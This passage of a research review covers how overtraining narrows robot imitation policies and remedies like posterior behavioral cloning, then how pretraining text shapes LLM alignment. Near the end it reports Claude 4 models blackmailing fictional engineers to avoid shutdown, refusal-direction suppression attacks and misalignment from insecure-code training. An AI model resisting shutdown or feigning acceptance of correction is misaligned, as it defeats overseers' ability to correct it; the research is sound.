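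| Task | Measure | Using the earlier checkpoint | Using the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threading | pass@1 | 0.371 | 0.321 |
| Threading | pass@32 | 0.886 | 0.812 |
| Mug Cleanup | pass@1 | 0.558 | 0.502 |
| Mug Cleanup | pass@32 | 0.914 | 0.866 |

The two checkpoints succeeded about equally often, but the earlier one could succeed from more starting positions, so its successes gave the new policy more varied examples.

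The earlier checkpoint also gave better results with reinforcement learning. This held on every MimicGen task when the training added a small correction to the frozen policy, and on four of five when it updated the whole policy. The researchers also trained networks on attempts from each checkpoint to predict which of two movements was more likely to succeed. The networks trained on the earlier checkpoint's attempts were more accurate, but they were right only 53% and 59% of the time on the two tasks, compared with 50% for guessing.

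On RoboCasa, the earlier checkpoint was also the better start for supervised finetuning, although both checkpoints received the same finetuning data. A lack of successful samples cannot explain this, because supervised finetuning does not depend on what the policy samples. The result looks more like the rigidity that Springer and colleagues found in overtrained language models. Extra passes may therefore both narrow what a policy tries and make it harder to change.

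Some much earlier checkpoints had a higher pass@10 but a lower success rate per attempt. Whether they overtook the others depended on the task and the amount of reinforcement learning. Pass@k at large k is therefore most useful for choosing between policies with similar success rates.

A test on a real robot gave a similar result. The researchers trained a policy on 680 demonstrations of pushing a T-shaped block into place, and compared it after 46 and 200 passes through the data. Each version made five attempts from each of 20 starting positions. The earlier version scored 10 points higher on pass@1 and 20 points higher on pass@5. The extra passes did not even improve reliability in this case, though 20 points amounts to only four starting positions.

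### Overfitting as the cause

To look for the cause, Sun and colleagues used a test like the one Kadkhodaie and colleagues used on image generators. They divided 1,000 Threading demonstrations into two training sets of 200 and a test set of 600, trained a policy on each training set, and gave both policies the same test situations and starting noise. The two policies' movements grew more similar at first, but grew apart later in training. Each policy's movements also became closer to its own training demonstrations than new demonstrations by the expert would be. The policies had first learned what the demonstrations had in common, and then the peculiarities of their own 200.

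The researchers also tested other possible causes by varying the denoising network from 24 million to 1 billion parameters. At every size, pass@10 peaked after roughly 200 to 300 passes and then declined to a similar level. Keeping the learning rate constant did not prevent the decline either, whereas Rofin and colleagues found that language models became sharper only when the learning rate fell. Halving the constant rate delayed both the fall in pass@10 and the rise in pass@1.

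With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 200, the decline was generally smaller, and on several tasks it came later. In these experiments, repeated training on the same demonstrations narrowed the policy, while adding distinct ones reduced the narrowing. Model size made little difference.

For one pair of checkpoints, the researchers traced most of the difference to the last two of ten denoising steps. Running only those two steps with the earlier checkpoint's weights restored most of the late policy's lost pass@10 but lowered its pass@1 somewhat. The last steps settle the fine details of a movement, so the late policy may have lost small variations in execution more than whole strategies.

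### Stopping earlier or adding generated examples

A developer can avoid part of the loss by stopping training at the right checkpoint. Measuring pass@k takes thousands of attempts, which is impractical on a real robot, so Sun and colleagues propose a substitute that needs only demonstrations held back from training. For each recorded situation, the policy generates many movements, and a program ranks them by their distance from the demonstrator's. The closest movements show whether the policy still produces good ones, and the farthest show how bad its mistakes are. The researchers score every checkpoint on both measures and choose the one whose weaker score is best. On Threading, this method picked the checkpoint after 350 training passes, as full pass@k measurements would have.

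Their other remedy, JointAug, adds artificial examples:

1. Train a second generative model to produce a situation and a suitable movement together.
2. Find the point in its training where its movements begin to lie closer to the training demonstrations than new demonstrations would.
3. Generate examples with five versions of the model saved from that point on, before it has overfitted much.
4. Train the robot policy on equal amounts of real and generated examples.

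With this method, pass@10 no longer fell late in training, and pass@1 stayed the same or improved. The effect was largest on a version of the assembly task that ordinary cloning rarely completed even with 500 demonstrations, where pass@10 rose from below 0.1 to about 0.8. Reinforcement learning starting from this policy then reached a success rate of over 80%, compared with near zero when starting from the ordinary policy.

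This is strong evidence that a weak starting policy can make later tuning fail completely, but weaker evidence for the argument about scale. The ordinary policy rarely succeeded even before tuning, and the remedy was more imitation training, on more varied examples.

### More demonstrations

Sun and Song (2026), in *From Prior to Pro*, varied the number of demonstrations directly. Their tuning method, DICE-RL, freezes the cloned policy and learns a correction:

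movement = π0(s, z) + c(s, z)

Here, s is the situation, z is the starting noise, π0 is the cloned policy and c is the correction. A penalty keeps the correction small, much as a KL penalty keeps a language model near its reference. The method removes the penalty where a learned estimate of future success, checked against actual results, is higher for the corrected movement. During practice, the robot generates several corrected movements and carries out the one with the highest estimate.

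On Transport, a long simulated task, policies were cloned from 50 to 150 demonstrations, in steps of 25. More demonstrations made later tuning faster and raised the best success rate it reached. If more distinct data limited tuning, it should have made tuning slower and lowered that rate.

Sun and Song varied the number of training passes and got the best results from intermediate checkpoints. They explain this by measuring how often the policy generates a movement almost as good as the best available and how varied its bad movements are. A small correction can fix a recurring mistake but has trouble with many different ones. More passes helped by making the bad movements more uniform, but also made good movements rarer.

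Variety among demonstrations can therefore be a drawback. Policies cloned on Transport from several people of mixed skill started with more good movements and a higher success rate than policies cloned from skilled operators, but they also made more varied mistakes and performed worse after tuning.

DICE-RL narrows the policy. Variety fell most where the estimated chance of success rose most. In the Tool Hang task, this was mainly before and during an insertion, while the arm's movements through open space stayed comparatively varied. The starting policy for that task, cloned from 50 demonstrations, succeeded 45% of the time, and its success rate passed 90% after about 2,000 practice attempts. These results fit premise 2, but partly because the penalty discourages large departures from the cloned policy. Selection and small corrections were enough for these tasks, but the results don't show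 what freer tuning could do.

### When the gain from tuning shrinks

An older experiment appears at first to support the argument about scale. In *PIRLNav*, Ramrakhya, Batra and colleagues (2023) trained a virtual robot to search unfamiliar houses for an object such as a bed or a plant. They cloned policies from up to 77,000 human demonstrations, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only success.

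| Demonstrations | Success after cloning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 52.0% | 61.9% |
| 77,000 | 64.1% | 70.4% |

Ramrakhya and colleagues report that reinforcement learning added 10.1 points after training on 20,000 demonstrations (the table implies 9.9) and 6.3 points after 77,000. The gain was smaller with more demonstrations, but the final result still improved, and a policy that already succeeds more often has less room to improve.

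In their analysis of 592 failures by the best policy, about 36% came from faults in the simulated houses, including cases where the robot found the right kind of object but the dataset had not labelled it. If no policy can succeed in those cases, the highest possible success rate is about 89%. On that assumption, reinforcement learning removed roughly a quarter of the avoidable failures with either number of demonstrations. The smaller gain then occurred because there were fewer avoidable failures to remove, not because the policy had become harder to improve.

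The kind of demonstration mattered more than the number. The researchers also generated demonstrations automatically, by computing the shortest path to the object from a map or by running a routine that explored the house until the object came into view. Training on 240,000 shortest paths gave a success rate of 6.4% in new houses, because the robot had no map and had never seen a demonstration of searching. Training on 70,000 explorations gave 44.9%, and adding more explorations did not consistently help.

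To compare how well the three kinds of policy could be tuned, the researchers chose versions that each succeeded about 48% of the time in a set of training houses. After reinforcement learning, success in new houses was 43.6% for the policy trained on shortest paths, 51.3% for explorations and 66.1% for human demonstrations. Before reinforcement learning, the human-demonstration policy had done slightly worse in new houses than the exploration policy.

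The shortest paths are an extreme case of narrowly selected data, since every example is efficient and none shows what to do when the object is out of sight. As in the arithmetic experiments of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, policies that were equally successful before tuning differed greatly in what tuning could achieve.

### Posterior behavioral cloning

Wagenmaker and colleagues ask what a cloned policy must retain for reinforcement learning to improve it. They define demonstrator action coverage. A policy π has it with parameter γ if, in every situation s and for every action a,

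π(a|s) ≥ γ·π_D(a|s)

where π_D is the demonstrator. With γ = 0.1, finding any of the demonstrator's actions takes at most ten times as many samples from the policy as from the demonstrator. The condition is stricter than a good coverage profile, which allows a model to miss a small share of what its source does.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a mug whose handle is against a wall. It can grasp the mug from the left, the right or above, or it can turn the mug first. The demonstrator turns the mug 5% of the time. If ten demonstrations include this situation, there is a 60% chance that the demonstrator turns the mug in none of them. In that case, a simple cloned policy would never turn the mug, and reinforcement learning based on its attempts could never reveal whether turning it works better.

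Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that cloning from too few demonstrations can leave out actions needed to match the demonstrator's performance. For any ε up to 1/8, they construct two environments and a demonstrator such that, with fewer than 1/(20ε) demonstrations, at least half the time no policy limited to the cloned actions comes within ε of the demonstrator's total reward.

The proven loss is small unless demonstrations are very scarce. With ε = 0.01, the result covers only datasets of fewer than five demonstrations. But in the same construction, where each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, a learner that relies on the cloned policy's attempts can fall short of the best possible policy by at least 0.5, however many attempts it observes. This loss can be much larger because a tuned policy could turn the mug every time, while a demonstrator who rarely turns it gains little from doing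 so.

Occasionally acting at random would let the policy try every possible action, but it would also worsen performance in situations the policy already handles well. To keep the performance guarantee of ordinary cloning, a developer would have to make random actions rarer as the number of demonstrations grows, so finding one particular action could take a very large number of attempts.

Posterior behavioral cloning instead adds variety where the demonstrations leave the demonstrator's behavior uncertain. Let n(s) be the number of times the situation occurs in the demonstrations, and n(s,a) the number of times the demonstrator then chose action a. If every possible demonstrator is equally plausible beforehand, the average over the demonstrators consistent with the data gives

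(n(s,a) + 1) / (n(s) + A)

where A is the number of possible actions. Suppose seven of the ten demonstrations grasp the mug from the left and three from above. Cloning gives probabilities of 70%, 30%, 0% and 0%, while this formula gives 57%, 29%, 7% and 7%. With a thousand demonstrations in the same proportions, the two missing actions would get only 0.1% each.

This is almost the same rule as that of the toy learner trained on texts about cars, with a starting count of 1 instead of 0.1. But the posterior formula uses the number of demonstrations, not the number of passes over them, so repeating the same ten demonstrations does not change its probabilities.

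The full theoretical method mixes the two distributions, with a weight of 1/max(A, H, log(HT)) on the posterior and the rest on ordinary cloning, where H is the number of steps in an attempt and T is the number of demonstrations. If the mug task has 20 steps, the weight is 1/20, and the policy turns the mug about once in 280 visits to this situation. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture keeps cloning's performance guarantee and achieves a γ of about 1/(A + H) for actions that are not too common, ignoring constants and logarithms. No method with the same guarantee can do much better than 1/A.

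Real robot movements are continuous, so there is nothing to count. The practical version estimates the uncertainty in another way:

1. Create many variants of the dataset by drawing demonstrations from it at random, with repeats allowed, and train a simple predictor of the demonstrator's movement on each. About 100 predictors worked best in one test.
2. In each situation, measure how much the predictors disagree.
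3. Train a diffusion policy on the original demonstrations, but add random noise to each recorded movement, with more noise where the predictors disagree more.

Where demonstrations are plentiful, the predictors agree and the method is practically the same as cloning. It needs no reinforcement learning during pretraining.

### Results in simulation and on a robot arm

Wagenmaker and colleagues compared the method with ordinary cloning and with cloning that adds the same amount of noise everywhere. In the main comparison, they ran each policy 2,000 times and trained a network on those attempts to estimate the value of a movement. The policy then generated several movements at each step and carried out the one with the highest estimate. The table shows success rates before and after this tuning.

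| Tasks | Ordinary cloning | Same noise everywhere | Posterior cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 71.0% → 68.1% | 68.0% → 76.1% | 69.7% → 81.3% |
| Can | 43.1% → 76.9% | 42.3% → 82.4% | 44.7% → 84.5% |
| Square | 17.9% → 54.4% | 17.8% → 54.2% | 18.1% → 56.8% |
| Libero, 16 tasks | 22.2% → 36.3% | 20.9% → 47.6% | 23.5% → 63.4% |

The three methods have nearly the same success rate before tuning, so that rate barely predicts how they differ afterwards. The benefit of posterior cloning is 27 points on Libero, where a single policy learned all 16 tasks, but about 2 points on Square. With other reinforcement learning methods, however, it also helped substantially on Square.

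On a real WidowX robot arm, the researchers trained policies to imitate ten demonstrations of putting an ear of corn in a pot. After 100 practice attempts, the ordinary policy improved from 3 successes out of 20 to 5, and the posterior policy from 7 to 13. They also tuned the same policies to pick up a banana, which the demonstrations did not include. The ordinary policy improved from 2 successes to 10, and the posterior policy from 4 to 16. The posterior policy was ahead before tuning on both tasks, and with only 20 trials, chance could have strongly affected the results.

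A further test on Lift examined whether a wider range of movements helps by making practice more informative or by giving the robot better options when it acts. Success was 82.7% when the ordinary policy practised and the posterior policy acted, about as high as when the posterior policy did both, but only 29.4% when the roles were reversed. The benefit in this test therefore came from better options. The robot could use the value estimates to identify a good movement, but the ordinary policy seldom generated one.

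Sun and colleagues found that posterior cloning on MimicGen preserved pass@10 better than ordinary cloning but lowered pass@1 on some tasks. They suggest that a changed movement may no longer suit the unchanged camera image paired with it. JointAug avoids this by generating the situation and the movement together, and achieved a higher pass@10.

### Several policies from the same data

Posterior cloning relies on disagreement between models trained on nearly the same demonstrations. *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026) shows that this disagreement can be a source of variety. Movements from one trained policy clustered tightly, while movements from three policies trained separately on identical data covered a much wider area. Part of the narrowness therefore comes from the individual training run, and a developer can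 recover some variety without collecting new demonstrations.

The researchers used the extra policies to collect practice attempts before reinforcement learning began. They kept the total number of attempts fixed and varied how many policies produced them. Tuning generally worked better with more policies, and best with five extra ones. The comparison of movements does not show how many of the additional movements were good, but the better tuning suggests that they were useful for learning the value estimates.

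Dong and colleagues also found some support for premise 2. They trained one network to estimate the value of movements under a nearly perfect cloned policy, and another under a policy that reinforcement learning had perfected. The two networks ranked movements only slightly differently. They infer that the cloned policy already produced a good share of the movements that were best after tuning.

### Movements that the demonstrations lack

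A robot can learn a new task without learning new movements. *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) took a policy cloned on 25 tasks in *Metaworld*, a set of simulated tasks, and used reinforcement learning to add others, such as new versions of opening a drawer or closing a window. The cloned policy learned them faster than a policy that started from scratch. This shows that imitation helped with new goals, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced new movements, because reaching, gripping and pulling may well have carried over from the original tasks.

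Large gains can also come from choosing better among familiar movements. *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) describes a humanoid robot in which one network proposes motions and another carries them out. On one terrain with stairs, reinforcement learning raised how often the robot chose the correct kind of motion from 0% to about 80%. The paper describes this as shifting the network's output toward the preferred mode, which is what premise 2 predicts.

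A starting score of zero can also be misleading, because a single failed attempt does not show that a policy could never succeed. Ramrakhya and colleagues selected searches on which the policy cloned from human demonstrations had failed, so its starting success rate on them was 0%. After reinforcement learning it was 57.2%, but the original policy would probably have succeeded at some of these searches on a second try.

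*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026) provides better evidence of new movements because it compared the movements themselves. A method that could only choose the original policy's starting noise stayed close to that policy's usual movements, while a method that learned corrections to the movements went beyond them. On a real two-armed robot, a policy adapted with one demonstration succeeded 40% of the time, and reinforcement learning raised this to 67%. The tuned robot corrected its mistakes in ways the researchers had not seen in the original policy's attempts.

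Those corrections were new compared with the policy's observed behavior, but they may still have been rare movements within its range, or movements from the large robot dataset used to train the underlying model, π0.5. The comparison used 33 samples per method, and a movement with a 2% chance of appearing in each sample would be missing from all 33 about half the time. Still, adding a correction can produce a movement that the original policy would not produce from any starting noise.

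*Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026), which describes the winning entry in the RoboEval robotics competition, reports that the organizers' demonstrations limited what the policy could achieve on some tasks. By exploring near the demonstrated movements, the policy could not find the useful strategies those demonstrations lacked, even though it made more than 240,000 practice attempts over the whole competition.

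The entrant solved this by writing programs that carried out better strategies using the exact positions of the objects. The programs varied their speed and grip and reacted to what happened, for example by pushing a book again if it did not overhang far enough. In each round, they produced 500 to 1,000 successful examples per task, from which the policy learned to do the same using only its cameras. So behavior that reinforcement learning could not find was still easy to teach once someone could demonstrate it.

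*Exploratory Midtraining for Robot Policies* (2026) addresses the same gap by examining how to collect data that covers basic movements broadly. Ordinary demonstrations mostly show competent people heading straight for a goal, so adding more of them may never show a robot what else its arm can do. The order of training can matter too. In the RoboEval entry, the programmed examples needed a large weight because the policy had already learned the style of the original demonstrations. The entrant expected that far fewer programmed examples would have been enough if the policy had trained on them from the start.

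## Whether pretraining supplies the behavior that alignment needs

Premise 3 is that imitation training removes some of the behavior that alignment requires. Most of the experiments so far measured whether a model could solve a problem or a robot could complete a task. Alignment also requires honesty, restraint and respect for people with different values, which no simple program can check for.

The behaviors that alignment needs are common in human text, unlike correct solutions to hard mathematics problems. People admit mistakes, refuse to do harm and explain views they don't share. A base model will often do the same when it continues such text, so getting the behavior every time is harder than finding it. If a model answers honestly 99% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance that 100 answers are all honest is only 37% (0.99^100). Sharpening is useful here, although it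 is a drawback when training depends on rare successes. Contested questions are an exception, because respecting different values can require varied answers, and Olmo 3 lost most of its variety on these questions after pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can also work without a simple checker. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models on realistic scenarios that targeted beneficial traits (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*). The models improved on dozens of alignment benchmarks, including some outside the training domains. But no set of scenarios covers every situation, and a model's behavior in the situations left out may depend on what it learned in pretraining.

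### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* (2023) describes a version of Meta's LLaMA model finetuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. According to a summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), human judges found its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of cases. The paper proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which format to use with people. This is an early claim related to premise 2.

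Later tests supported only part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), models learned the style and format of a task from about 100 examples, but further finetuning kept improving their reasoning and helped them use facts from after their pretraining data ended. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolated the shallow part of what alignment changes and added only that part to base models. This made them safe and non-toxic, but they still did worse than fully aligned models on school mathematics and on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. Avoiding harmful answers may therefore require a shallower change than avoiding false ones.

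"Superficial" had no exact meaning until Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, defined it through program length:

C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model's weights θ

The program may contain finetuning examples, adjusted weights or a prompt, and its length includes all of them. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that need a long program from scratch need only a short one with a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the minimum length, so the researchers measured the shortest programs they could find. On some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough to adapt a model to a high score, but reaching the best scores with pretrained models typically took megabytes or gigabytes. Post-trained models reached the same scores with far shorter programs, so post-training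 had made the ability much easier to reach, even if the pretrained models already had it.

By this measure, behavior that a short prompt can draw out takes very little information to reach, however rare it is by default. For example, the prompt "Set out both cases and leave the judgment to the reader" takes fewer than 60 bytes.

### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects a character more than a format. If so, traits would come in bundles, and a developer could get behavior that no training example showed. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a model on text stating that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told it was Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

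As this account predicts, the broad malice that can follow training on insecure code disappears if the user explicitly asks for such code. Writing it is then a sign of following instructions rather than of malice.

Measurements inside networks support the same conclusion. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. Directions taken from early pretraining checkpoints still changed the same traits in the post-trained model. This shows that post-training keeps the old directions, but it doesn't rule out that post-training also adds new ones. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that current tools may find reused features more easily than new ones.

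Another of their experiments fits less neatly. They wrote a user's message that promised a harmless task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, then had the model continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Its base model usually split about evenly across many versions of the test. The tuned model was writing the user's words, so its preference for the harmless task had spread beyond the Assistant character.

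Marks and colleagues do not think such observations settle how complete their account is. They also cite conflicting evidence on whether post-training only elicits abilities that models already have. Models have struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, but small models finetuned on difficult chess puzzles seem to have learned the skill from scratch. They expect that much larger post-training runs could make elicitation a less accurate description of what post-training does.

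If the account is roughly right, premise 3 depends on whether the pretraining text contains a suitable character. Much fiction about AI contains unsuitable ones.

### Changing the text about AI

Developers can change which characters a model learns to imitate by changing its pretraining text. In 2023, Korbak and colleagues labelled each sentence of the pretraining data as good or bad according to human preferences, then prompted the trained model to produce the good kind. In their models, which had only 124 million parameters, using the labels throughout pretraining reduced offensive text more than using them only for the last tenth of the data.

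*Alignment Pretraining* tested the effect of pretraining on text about AI. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining, a final stage of pretraining with better or more specialized data. One model trained on ordinary text. Another trained on text filtered with a blocklist, which removed most discussion of AI and about 9% of the pretraining documents. Two more trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action when given two options.

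| Pretraining text | Questions matched to the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples helped much more than removing bad ones. After the same finetuning and DPO, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained with added aligned documents chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Its scores on seven tests of general ability were 2 to 4 points lower on average. However, the questions were simple choices, the post-training included no reinforcement learning, and the added documents did not prevent the broad misalignment that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples.

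In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of these documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code without any safety training. The aligned documents still helped on similar questions. On realistic conversations, documents about good and bad AI mostly had similar effects, and both did at least as well as no added documents. On tests where the model acted as an agent, average results did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make alignment failures more salient to the model, which would help it learn good behavior during reinforcement learning.

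In Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid a shutdown. They attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations without tools. They argue that in an unfamiliar setting, the model reverted to the behavior that pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in a dramatic story. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

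Training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's description of the character it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AI systems reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning that rewarded harmless behavior. OpenAI's reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers instead, which may explain part of the disagreement. The documents also differed, so the two results don't show which difference mattered.

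### Adding material early or late

Scale would matter to premise 3 if a long period of ordinary pretraining made missing behavior harder to add. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) inserted short comments into about a tenth of the pretraining documents. Each comment used the first-person voice of the intended assistant to evaluate the text against a set of written principles. They trained one model on the comments throughout pretraining and another on the same comments only during midtraining.

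The early model chose the risky option in unfamiliar moral dilemmas about 4 percentage points less often than the late model at 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and 19 points less often at 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The gap widened because early comments became more effective. The early model's advantage over a model with no comments grew from about 2 points to 18. Late comments did not help at either size, so the wider gap does not show that scale makes values harder to add late.

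The early comments also affected behavior that finetuning did not cover. When the researchers removed every finetuning example that cited a particular principle, the model trained with early comments still cited it at 21% of the usual rate on average, while the model trained without comments never did. For resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals), late comments worked at least as well as early ones. The benefit in moral dilemmas depended on finetuning written in the same style as the comments.

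Minder and colleagues used only supervised finetuning for post-training, normally on 300,000 conversations, so their conclusion that post-training cannot install values a model did not learn in pretraining is too strong. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding aligned documents only in a final 1 billion tokens of training worked almost as well as adding them throughout, with misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2%.

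Research on specialist subjects shows more clearly what is lost by saving data for finetuning. DatologyAI's *The Finetuner's Fallacy* compared 1-billion-parameter models that saw a subject's data only in finetuning with models that also saw it in pretraining, using 300 million tokens of data per subject. The models that saw it in both stages had a final prediction error 0.8% lower for chemistry, 1.5% lower for mathematical proofs and 2.0% lower for music notation. They also forgot less general knowledge during finetuning.

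The advantage was larger when ordinary pretraining contained little related material. For translation from English to Japanese, it grew from about 2% to 5% as the share of Japanese text in pretraining fell from 10% to 0.1%. Under-represented material is harder to add later, but models still learned it in finetuning, and the differences in error were small. Repetition also did less harm in a broad mixture. A model pretrained on more than 33 repetitions of the music data overfitted less in finetuning than one that had not been pretrained on it.

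*Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects in Pre- and Post-Training* (2026) studies this kind of imbalance mathematically and in small GPT-2 models. In one experiment, a fifth of the features in the pretraining data had a tenth of the variance of the rest, and the post-training data varied in other ways. The paper mainly concludes that balanced and diverse pretraining data builds hidden abilities that post-training can later activate. Supervised finetuning works best with a few difficult examples, because too many can damage what pretraining built. Reinforcement learning benefits from more data, provided the tasks are not too hard. These results support a version of premise 3 about unbalanced data, but give no reason to expect harm from a larger amount of balanced data.

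Putting a motive into pretraining text does not guarantee that the tuned model will always act on it. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, either by a charter of rules or by the lowest price. They midtrained a 110-billion-parameter model on 190 million tokens about clerks who followed the charter, then finetuned it on 8,192 assignments where both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

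Replacing just 164 of those finetuning examples with ones that favored price reduced this to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The model could evidently act on either motive, and a small change in the finetuning data was enough to switch between them. In this case, the danger for a developer was more that later training could easily select the bad behavior than that imitation had removed the good one.

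### Removing harmful knowledge

Developers sometimes want a narrower model because it has fewer behaviors for a hostile user to elicit. *Alignment Pretraining* cites earlier work in which careful data filtering left models with very little knowledge of chosen technical subjects.

Refusals give weaker protection than filtering harmful documents out of the training data. When Minder and colleagues suppressed the direction in a model's internal activity that produces refusals, every model they tested became vulnerable, including one that had not learned from harmful documents. Such an attack can release only information the model has already learned. A user could still put the missing information in the prompt or finetune the model on it, so filtering makes misuse harder but does not rule it out.

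Filtering is less suited to removing bad tendencies, because a model may need to know about bad behavior to avoid it. Minder and colleagues kept a model from learning harmful text, and it prioritized values much as the ordinary model did. In *Alignment Pretraining*, the model pretrained with extra documents about misaligned AI behaved better after post-training than the model pretrained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that if a model learns about a bad behavior early, later training may be able to target that behavior more easily.

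Useful knowledge can also be dangerous, as in biology or computer security. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an alternative to filtering that confines such knowledge to parts of the model that a developer can switch on or off. The developer could then give only trusted users access to it.

### Behavior that few people have shown

Premise 3 is most plausible for behavior with almost no human examples, such as accepting correction from someone less capable. Partial precedents include a surgeon who respects a patient's refusal of treatment and a general who obeys an elected minister who knows less about war. But neither the surgeon nor the general is more capable than the other person at nearly everything, and neither has to accept being rewritten. Marks and colleagues list comfort with being turned off or modified among the traits that seldom appear in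 fiction. If a model lacks such behavior, the cause is probably a gap in the data, not scale.

A model may be able to compose the behavior that alignment needs from familiar parts, such as deferring to a legitimate decision, objecting openly and not resisting. Kutasov and colleagues provide some support for this. They finetuned Claude on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. In tests where the model itself faced such a dilemma, this reduced misconduct as much as finetuning on 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests.

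Giving reasons for good behavior seemed to reduce misconduct more than showing correct actions alone. Examples of the AI behaving well in situations like the tests reduced misconduct from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethics of the choice, misconduct fell to about 3%. A model that has learned why an AI should accept correction may therefore apply that reason in situations its examples did not include.

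Other results are less encouraging. Yuan and colleagues' models learned to combine functions only when training rewarded combinations. Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of finetuning. The 110-billion-parameter model followed those two rules 53% of the time if midtraining had covered them and 19% of the time otherwise. For a 27-billion-parameter model, midtraining raised the rate only from 26% to 37%. In a second test, with an invented programming language, models followed the omitted rules less often as finetuning on the other rules continued.

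The alternative is to demonstrate the behavior in new data. Marks and colleagues recommend adding unusual but desirable AI characters to pretraining text, and *Alignment Pretraining* did something close to this. In one of its test questions, an AI designing its successor must choose between its developers' goals and its own. For each question in the matched set, the researchers generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI made the aligned choice in a similar situation.

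Midtraining helped less when Baines and colleagues replaced examples of clerks applying the two omitted rules with the same amount of text describing clerks who obeyed them. A model may therefore learn less from a document that only states that an AI accepts correction than from a story that shows an AI doing so in a particular disagreement.

These answers overlap because language models wrote the demonstrations. A model trained on human text can already combine what people have written about deference, disagreement and machines to describe an AI that lets less capable people change it. Larger imitators will probably write such stories better, which counts against the idea that scale removes the behavior. But the model that learns from the stories is not yet more capable than its overseers. Once it is, they may be unable to tell whether it has accepted a correction or only appears to have,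 and none of these experiments tests that case.
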